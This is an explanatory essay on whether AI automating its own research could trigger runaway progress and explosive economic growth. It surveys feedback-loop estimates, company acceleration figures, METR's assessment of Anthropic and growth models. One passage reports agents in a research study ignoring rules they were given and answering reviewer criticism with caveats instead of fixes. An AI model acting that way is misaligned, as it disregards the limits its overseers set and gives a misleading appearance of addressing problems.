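Other parts of the economy could still strengthen a software loop that is too weak to sustain itself. Better AI can help design chips, and it can earn money that pays for more chips and data. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) study these connections in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for acceleration in which the strengths of three feedback channels add up. If, for example, the software loop has a strength of 0.6, revenue spent on training compute and data adds 0.3, and revenue spent on compute for research adds 0.2, the total is 1.1. Progress would accelerate, even though none of the channels could sustain the acceleration alone.

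According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and his co-authors also found that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks are hard to automate. *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes improving chip technology from producing more chips. It argues that feedback through either would start more gradually than feedback through software but could eventually become very fast.

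These loops are slow in calendar time. A company can use better software almost immediately, but better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The financial part also depends on confidence, because investors still fund much of AI companies' spending. If investors expected progress to slow, they could cut the funding that would have sustained it.

### Two sceptical calculations

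The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, dated September 2026, suggests that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks.

They assume that doubling research effort doubles efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI's data imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. To complete the loop, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so each point must raise it by about 15 percent.

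The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points would be only about 9 percent per point.

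The result depends heavily on that productivity figure. The table keeps the other inputs the same and varies how much AI has raised research productivity over the 16 points. The values 1.4 and 2 are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in METR's survey.

| Total rise in research productivity | Gain per ECI point | How much stronger the loop must become |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 7 times |
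| 2 times | 4% | 3.6 times |
| 4 times | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 12 times | 17% | Already at the threshold |

The threshold depends just as much on efficiency growth. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold for all software progress. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, and a fourfold productivity gain would pass it.

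An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. Suppose AI raised productivity by only 10 percent over the first eight points, and the rest of a fourfold gain came over the last eight. The recent gain would then be more than 17 percent per point, slightly above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gains per point to be rising. They cite as one sign OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. In an earlier note, two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calibration is better evidence about which numbers to measure than about how close the threshold is.

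The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical, estimating in a September 2026 guest essay for the newsletter Noahpinion that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. With the other inputs that Cunningham and colleagues use, his estimate would imply that AI had raised research productivity by only 1.3 to 1.6 times over those 16 points. The two calculations could therefore differ largely because of different views of how much AI helps researchers today.

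Naam also argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. On OpenAI's internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86 percent of the time. The task length at which they succeeded 80 percent of the time averaged about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026. On METR's coding tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded 80 percent of the time on three-hour tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap does not measure the exaggeration exactly.

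The trend in OpenAI's data matters more for an explosion than the level, because Tadepalli's condition depends on how fast the horizon grows. Naam reports that July's results were similar to the average for the whole period. If the horizon had doubled every 131 days, July's horizon should have been about 60 percent longer than that average. But Tadepalli's capability condition requires a doubling only about every 15 months, which would have made July's horizon only about 15 percent longer. Staff may also have given AI harder tasks as it improved. The data cast doubt on Tadepalli's estimate of 3.45 for capability returns but do not show that those returns are below 1.

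Naam expects AI to become superhuman in fields where computers can check the answers, such as formal mathematics and parts of programming. He doubts this will lead to runaway progress everywhere without a major conceptual breakthrough. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. AI could quickly get better at improving algorithms while progressing more slowly on work that needs other kinds of data or judgment. AI research might then speed up sharply, with much less effect on biology or the wider economy.

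### What AI researchers and forecasters expect

Field and colleagues found wide agreement that AI could automate AI research, but not about what would follow. Twenty of their 25 interviewees named this automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 cited technical constraints as a reason to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

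Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers see new systems first, but their employers have to impress investors, and strong believers in AI are more likely to work at these companies. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, and one said that colleagues might treat anyone who raised the subject as a crackpot.

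The interviews do not show how common these views are, because only 25 of the 182 invited researchers accepted. Field and colleagues conducted them in August and September 2025, before coding agents spread rapidly inside AI companies in 2026.

In a METR study from August 2025, forecasters considered a large acceleration possible but unlikely. They estimated the chance that growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with software efficiency, would triple by 2029, a pace at which six years of progress would take two. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median estimate was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction.

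In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a more striking forecast, giving a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are compatible, because an AI system could build its successor without speeding up progress much if r were below 1 or experiments used up the available chips.

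## Measured acceleration at AI companies

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing figures on how much AI speeds up their own research. Some figures count the tasks that AI agents complete, and others track how fast the companies' models improve. Under Jones's model, the two should differ widely, because large gains on some tasks produce much smaller gains in research overall.

### OpenAI's success rates

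OpenAI sorts the tasks that its researchers give coding agents in their daily work by how long each would take a person, then estimates how often the agents complete them without help. In its November 2026 report, the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success depended heavily on the type of work. According to the iXBT article, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 72 percent at answering technical questions, but only 29 percent at building environments for training and testing models and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories, with 69 percent for communication,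 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for research infrastructure.

Doubling an AI agent's success rate can cut the average cost of a task by much less than half. Suppose a three-hour task costs $300 in a researcher's pay, an agent's attempt costs $20, and checking the attempt costs $50. If the attempt fails, the researcher does the task. At a success rate of 23 percent, trying the agent first costs $301 on average, so it saves nothing. At 46 percent, it costs $232, so the same budget covers about 1.3 times as many of these tasks.

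The rates also depend on which tasks researchers assign, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the mix as the models improved. The rates would understate progress if staff chose harder tasks, and overstate it if staff got better at judging what agents can do.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates how long a task can be before agents become unreliable. After adjusting for unclear assignments and faulty tools, he calculates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. Google's figure is about nine minutes. Forecasts based on benchmark scores imply lengths 33 and 41 times greater. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than such forecasts predict.

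Progress looks faster when measured at lower success rates. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. An agent that finishes a long task one time in three is useful if a researcher can check the result quickly. When checking takes nearly as long as the task, agents are useful only for tasks they complete reliably, which are those of up to 16 minutes.

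The iXBT article reports that agents' work at OpenAI rose from the equivalent of 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, and that more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. But staff said that people had supplied most of the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the core ideas. Some in pre-training had worked out solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that it had suggested important ideas.

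### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic's figure measures how much of the work the AI directed, while OpenAI measures whether an agent finished an assigned task.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model may give too much credit to work by a similar model, or overlook a conversation in which a researcher settled the main question before Claude started. These errors could affect the trend in the ratings as well as their level if the company's working habits changed between February and August.

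The index is the closest public measure of Jones's automation share, but it probably overstates how many tasks people have given up, because they still spend time supervising. Benjamin Todd, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, extrapolates from the data that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. This assumes the remaining work will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of the work was.

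### Two unpublished research questions

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a test of agents on research with no obvious end point, run by a team led from Princeton University. Researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers set out their main research questions. Agents then had six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use, to answer the questions and write their own papers. The agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online. The original researchers reviewed the agents' two papers and unambiguously rejected both.

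The team spent more than 100 hours analysing the agents' logs to find out why. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers but quickly dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed course after that. AI reviewing tools identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

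The agents also managed their resources badly. Both runs ended with hours remaining and more than half of the model-use budget unspent, though the instructions had encouraged the agents to spend it. The agents ignored rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew AI had written the submissions and may have preferred the approach they had spent months on themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the study, are known sceptics of explosive AI progress, though they recruited collaborators with other views and reported the disagreements. One disagreement was over whether the agents lacked creativity or had got stuck on an early idea and could not use feedback.

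A reader noted that the study tested a model together with the software that organised its work. Better software might fix how the agents budget time and money without changing the model. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Still, the failures match the account of OpenAI's researchers, who say that agents do much of the engineering while people choose what to pursue and notice when it isn't working.

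### Programmers with and without AI

Randomised trials avoid the worst problems of company figures because they randomly assign when people may use AI. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers were 19 percent slower with AI but believed it had sped them up. The tools have since improved so much that the 19 percent figure is out of date. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of how much AI helps them.

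METR's next trial had problems because developers had come to depend on AI. METR (2026) explained in February that the study was missing the developers with the highest expectations of AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed also said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some people have cited the results as an 18 percent productivity gain, which Bowley (2026) warns against in *METR’s developer productivity research*.

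METR thinks its estimate is probably too low. Suppose AI makes developers three times as fast on a fifth of their work, which they keep out of the trial, and 1.2 times as fast on the rest. The trial would measure a speed-up of 1.2, but the speed-up across all their work would be 1.36. METR thinks only a minority of developers and tasks are missing from the trial, which limits the bias, but the heaviest users of AI are likely to be among those missing.

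A trial with researchers at an AI company would be more useful. According to The Decoder, METR says comparing the same researchers with and without AI would be extremely informative but hard to organise.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies AI has more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree.

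A simple version of the argument assumes that researchers spent half their time on coding and half on other work, then reallocated their time optimally when AI made coding faster. With the kind of average Jones uses, an eightfold rise in code means that research output rose 2.7-fold if σ is 0.5, 2.8-fold if σ is 1 and 2.9-fold if σ is 2.

The answer barely depends on σ because researchers who face strong bottlenecks have little use for extra code. If research needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, they could at most double their code before running out of time for the other work. A large rise in code would therefore be a sign that the other work had also sped up, provided the code was worth writing.

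Kwa's weakest assumption is that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". If useful code rose only fourfold, research output would double with σ at 1. If coding had also taken only a quarter of researchers' time, output would rise by a factor of 1.4.

Staff give higher estimates. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold, The Decoder reports. By October, users of the company's best internal model put their gain at about 12-fold on average in informal Slack polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain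 is not the same as the company's.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR tried to measure Anthropic's overall pace directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, examining internal data and holding about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

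The main estimate is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The estimate depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that the figure may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Weighing all the evidence, METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but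 would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

Much of the case for a lasting acceleration comes from three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

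If only released models are counted, a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos could explain the scores. Todd suggests two possible causes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic had been behind its rivals and may have caught up. It may also have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, since Mythos seems to cost about five times as much as earlier models. A company cannot keep making increases of that size, so its progress would slow again afterwards.

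With the unreleased models included, a jump alone fits the scores poorly. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits them quite well. On this reading, Anthropic did speed up, but by less than a factor of two.

METR acknowledges two further limits, according to Infobae. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on other work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration.

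### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration, though it considers this estimate substantially uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

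METR reasons partly by elimination. It is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, and steady compute growth cannot explain a change in the trend because it was already part of the earlier one. Interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having caused a doubling, and staff described AI more as an assistant to researchers than as a researcher.

Experiment compute and staff are harder to rule out. If Tadepalli is right that extra research compute brings AI's share below half, AI's contribution would be 1.5 or less. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think Anthropic's faster-growing spending and other inputs can probably explain much of the speed-up, though they do not settle how much AI contributed.

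The contributions of AI and compute may also be hard to separate in principle. If AI's help prompts a company to buy more chips for its researchers, one could credit the resulting progress to AI, to the chips or to both. The distinction matters for forecasts because a company can't raise its spending faster and faster for long.

If the staff's 12-fold estimate were correct and experiment compute stayed the same, research output would rise 1.85-fold, assuming equal cost shares and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between labour and compute. That is close to what METR measured. With σ at 1, output would rise 3.5-fold. The gap between the staff's estimate and METR's roughly 2-fold figure could therefore come from a strong compute bottleneck, or from staff overestimating their gains as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, and self-reports can do little to settle which.

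### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. According to Zvi, the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which would have been especially useful for testing Jones's model.

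METR reported seeing no evidence of major limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in its current view. It also says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

A bottleneck can slow research without preventing progress. METR's conclusion is therefore evidence against an imminent halt, but it provides little evidence about how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

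Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, worsening the risks that concern METR. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but finds it hard to say by how much.

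### Other estimates of the pace

Anthropic's public estimates were more cautious. In a document published in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. According to Zvi, the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 in September.

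METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The difference from "not yet 2" is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it matters for Anthropic's safety commitments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thinks they may have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

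Acceleration appears smaller at other companies. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.2 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the industry's leading edge since late 2024. According to dprkay, Anthropic's recent trend on METR's chart is 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

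OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so if AI assistance had doubled Anthropic's pace, one might expect a clearer effect at OpenAI too. Anthropic may use AI better, or may have gained more from catching up. The companies calculate their indices separately, so a point on one may not be quite equivalent to a point on the other. Still, the comparison makes it harder to conclude that current AI normally doubles the pace of AI research.

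### A doubling in Jones's model

Suppose METR's central estimate is right and AI caused the whole increase. Jones's formula shows what this would require with his usual values of −1 for θ, half for the share of tasks done by machines and one third for the non-labour share.

| Speed-up | Rise in M with no new automation | Human tasks AI must take over if M rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.5 times | None |
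| 1.5 times | 5 times | None |
| 1.8 times | 18 times | 5% |
| 2 times | 68 times | 12% |
| 3 times | Impossible | 35% |

Without new automation, doubling the speed of research per dollar would require machines 68 times as productive, which seems far too much for one year. A little automation makes the doubling easy to reach, because a tenfold rise in machine productivity (M) is enough if AI also takes over 12 percent of the tasks that people used to do. Combined with the same tenfold rise, Anthropic's figure of 26 percent, taken at face value, would give a speed-up of about 2.6.

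A twofold speed-up is therefore consistent with strong bottlenecks. To produce it with M up tenfold, AI would have to take over about 1 percent of human tasks if θ is −1/4, 12 percent if θ is −1, and 18 percent if θ is −2. Nobody can yet measure the automation of research accurately enough to tell 12 percent from 18. These values of θ are hard to distinguish at a speed-up of two, but they lead to very different forecasts for later years.

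### When most of the money goes on chips

Jones's non-labour share of one third fits Anthropic poorly, because the company spends most of its R&D money on compute.

Raising s_X in the formula to, say, three quarters would wrongly raise its ceiling to 16, because the formula assumes that better machines make all machine tasks cheaper. Much of the compute runs experiments, and a more capable AI worker does not make a calculation on a chip any cheaper. This spending therefore resembles a laboratory's spending on centrifuges and telescopes.

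Suppose a company spends 65 percent of its research budget on experiments, 25 percent on people and 10 percent on running AI workers. With θ at −1, AI workers that became perfect and free at their present tasks would speed up research by a factor of only 1.23. If they also took over all the human tasks, the speed-up would reach 2.4. To double progress per dollar, perfect AI workers would have to take over about 77 percent of the human tasks. With the standard values, taking over only 12 percent was enough when combined with a tenfold rise in M. METR's interviews suggest that AI at Anthropic is still mostly an assistant, which is hard to reconcile with AI doing 77 percent of the human tasks.

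Choosing better experiments could close part of the gap by getting more from the same chips. A larger budget would close it faster, because METR measured progress per year and Jones's formula gives progress per dollar. If the company's research budget had grown to 1.5 times what its earlier trend implied, AI would need to raise progress per dollar only 1.33-fold. Perfect AI workers could then achieve that increase by taking over 14 percent of the human tasks.

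Bottlenecks might also be weaker than Jones assumes. With θ at −1/4 and no extra budget, automating 12 percent of the human tasks would be enough to double progress per dollar. Distinguishing weaker bottlenecks from a larger budget would require data on the company's yearly spending on experiments, people and AI workers. METR saw internal figures on headcount, training compute and agent use, but outsiders cannot check them.

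## From faster research to faster economic growth

If AI made one field of research ten times faster, the economy would not grow ten times faster, because of what Benjamin Jones calls a "double bottleneck": slow tasks hold back progress within each field, and slow fields hold back the economy. For the whole economy to grow ten times faster, AI would have to overcome the bottlenecks in a large share of research fields.

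### A fast industry and a slow one

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* explains the second bottleneck with an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. A similar economy, with software in place of think-pieces, can illustrate both bottlenecks. Suppose people spend equally on software and construction, and productivity in each grows by 2 percent a year.

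AI then improves research in both industries. In software research, machines become 11 times as productive and take over 80 percent of human tasks, which makes research ten times as fast with Benjamin Jones's usual values. In construction research, machines become five times as productive but take over no new tasks, so research becomes only 1.5 times as fast. If discoveries do not get harder to make, productivity now grows by 20 percent a year in software and 3 percent in construction.

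The table shows what happens to the economy if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two products is 0.5 and people and capital can move freely between the industries.

| Years after AI arrives | Share of spending on software | Overall productivity growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 32% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 18% | 5.8% |
| 30 | 9% | 4.4% |
| 50 | 2% | 3.3% |

Software research stays ten times faster throughout, but software becomes so cheap that it hardly affects total growth, which falls towards the 3 percent rate in construction. The first bottleneck limits progress in construction immediately, while the second takes decades to appear because software first has to become much cheaper relative to construction.

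The second bottleneck might take effect sooner in a real economy. Software accounts for only about 2 percent of American GDP, so an economy with that starting share would begin at the bottom row of the table. On the other hand, the example ignores how one field can help another. Better software might speed up research in construction, the slow field.

The shift in spending is called Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. Computers are a good example. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that information technology's share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Businesses use far more computing power than they did in 2000, but its price has fallen faster than its use has grown.

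Benjamin Jones thinks health has the same structure. The body depends on many organs, and the failure of any one can be fatal, so a cure for one disease leaves people exposed to all the others. Much longer lives would require progress against cancer, heart disease, dementia and many other conditions.

### When machines do everything

Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked with Philippe Aghion on a 2019 model of AI and economic growth in which machines gradually take over tasks from people, in both research and production. Automation lets people concentrate on fewer tasks, so they get more of each one done, but it also spreads the machines over more tasks. As Charles Jones and Tonetti summarise the model, bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth, but growth can still become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

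The explosion is possible because a fully automated economy can make more of every input it needs. Suppose such an economy has machines worth 2.5 times its yearly output, invests 20 percent of output in new machines and loses 5 percent of its machines to wear each year. Its stock of machines then grows by 3 percent a year. If new ideas double what each machine produces, the stock grows by 11 percent a year at the same investment rate, and another doubling raises this to 27 percent. The machines also do the research, so later doublings can come faster than earlier ones.

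An economy without human workers could still run short of energy, land or raw materials. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, accepts that such limits could matter but objects that people who cite them rarely calculate how much growth the limits would allow. A limit that stopped growth at 50 times today's output would still allow an enormous acceleration.

### Seventy years of automation

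The 2019 model shows what is possible but does not estimate how quickly it might happen. In *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Charles Jones and Tonetti tried to estimate the speed by measuring past automation in the United States. Their figures come from a March 2026 draft they marked as preliminary. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the paper in November.

In their model, firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Its bottlenecks are stronger than Benjamin Jones usually assumes, with a σ of 0.3, or a θ of about −2.3 on his scale. Most of the data come from official statistics. But to find out when machines took over each task, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated them in each decade.

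By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Automating a task brought no immediate gain, because firms switch when a person and a machine cost the same. The gain came later, because machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

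Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Productivity would have risen by about 12 percent over those 73 years, instead of about 2.4-fold. Better machines would have made the tasks already automated very cheap, but the tasks still done by people would have held back growth.

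The finding supports Benjamin Jones's view that the share of tasks AI takes over matters more than how good it is at them. But the exact figure depends heavily on the assumptions. The loss is 57 percent when σ is 0.1 and 134 percent when σ is 0.5. A loss above 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half. If tasks moved to machines at only half the rate that ChatGPT estimated, the data would no longer show that machines improved much faster than people, and the draft gives no figure for the lost growth in that case.

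### Unlimited software

In the same model, if tasks that account for a share s of GDP became unlimited and free, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(1/|θ|).

| What becomes unlimited | Share of GDP | Gain with σ = 0.3 | Gain with σ = 0.5 | Gain with σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Half of all human work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Unlimited software would therefore raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less at the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They apply the second row to cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer.

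These gains leave out the value of using people and equipment elsewhere once the automated tasks no longer need them. Benjamin Jones's formula includes this saving, which is why his exponent is larger by one. With σ at 0.5, if all the displaced workers moved to other tasks and were equally productive there, unlimited software would raise GDP by 4 percent and unlimited cognitive work would multiply it by 2.25. Many office workers would have trouble becoming electricians or nurses, so the actual gain might fall between the two calculations.

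The calculation also covers only the production of goods and services. Unlimited software could speed up research as well, and the resulting discoveries could eventually be worth far more than 2 percent of GDP.

### Two projections

Jones and Tonetti include research by letting the economy spend part of its output on finding new ideas. Ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Discoveries also become harder to make as ideas accumulate. Jones and Tonetti set φ, the parameter that governs this effect, at −2, so doubling the stock of ideas takes seven times as much research as people have already done.

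In the first projection, machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business. Economic growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

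Infinite income is impossible, so the model stops being useful by that date. The second projection also starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate. Jones and Tonetti present the two projections as extremes and expect the future to be a mixture of both.

Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the slower projection, however, growth looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so ordinary growth statistics would be almost no help in predicting which will happen.

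The slower projection is also very close to the threshold for a growth explosion. Under the paper's approximate formula, growth eventually explodes if machines take over more than about 1.75 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The historical estimate is 1.7 percent, but it relies on ChatGPT's judgments about past automation, which are not accurate enough to show which side of the threshold the true rate is on. Crossing the threshold narrowly would probably make little difference for decades, because growth near it accelerates very slowly.

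The faster projection has changed more between versions than the slower one. In the May 2026 slides for Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the faster projection, while the slower one barely differs from the March draft. Two months after that talk, Jones went on leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic. According to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his essay on the same subject, the company approached him only after he had finished the essay.

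### Why growth could be faster

Jones and Tonetti's model treats research like any other activity, so in the model AI can't automate research sooner than it automates the rest of the economy. Many optimists expect AI to automate research first. Dominic Coey points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model has only one stock of ideas and doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself while hospitals and building sites stay much as they are.

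Coey suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third way to do a task, alongside people and ordinary machines. This could matter a great deal because the human workforce in the model grows by only 1 percent a year. If digital workers began as the equivalent of 1 percent of the workforce and doubled every year, they would outnumber people in seven years. But they would remove a bottleneck only if they could do the tasks that ordinary machines cannot, so even a billion digital programmers would add little to an economy short of nurses.

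Coey also doubts that AI will leave the model's research parameters unchanged. Besides raising φ, it might help scientists avoid duplicated effort and explore more promising hypotheses, so extra research spending would bring more progress. If so, estimates from the past 70 years would understate what research can achieve with AI.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, arguing that σ no longer matters much once humans no longer do the slowest tasks, and that general-purpose robots will do most physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. Charles Jones expects that caring for a confused patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class will remain human tasks for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor thinks that within a few years AI will do whichever of these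 tasks the economy needs for growth.

The argument about σ is sound, because the drag on growth in Jones and Tonetti's model comes from people improving slowly. But the forecast depends almost entirely on when it expects robots to arrive. Its main evidence is AI's rapid progress on computer-based tasks, and the two sides disagree about whether that progress will carry over to physical work.

### Slow adoption of new ideas

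A discovery raises productivity only when businesses use it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea improves machines and workers everywhere at once, so even the slower projection may be too fast in its early decades. Charles Jones notes in his May slides that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a robot car race in 2005 showed they could work. RAND argues that gains from AI could likewise need large complementary investments and require companies to reorganise.

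The delay can be long even when businesses keep adopting new methods at a steady rate. Suppose that each year they close a twentieth of the gap between their own methods and the best available, and that AI doubles the pace of discovery, from one that supports 2 percent productivity growth to one that supports 4 percent. Productivity growth would be only about 2.8 percent after ten years and 3.3 percent after twenty. It would eventually reach 4 percent, so slow adoption of this kind postpones the acceleration without reducing it. Rules or customs that permanently kept some discoveries out of use would do more damage.

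Slow adoption could also help explain why more research has not brought faster growth. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, reports that the share of inventors in the workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth lagged. Economists usually conclude that ideas are getting harder to find. But the figures would look much the same if inventors were as productive as ever and businesses had become slower to use their inventions. In that case, AI that produced more inventions would do little to speed up adoption.

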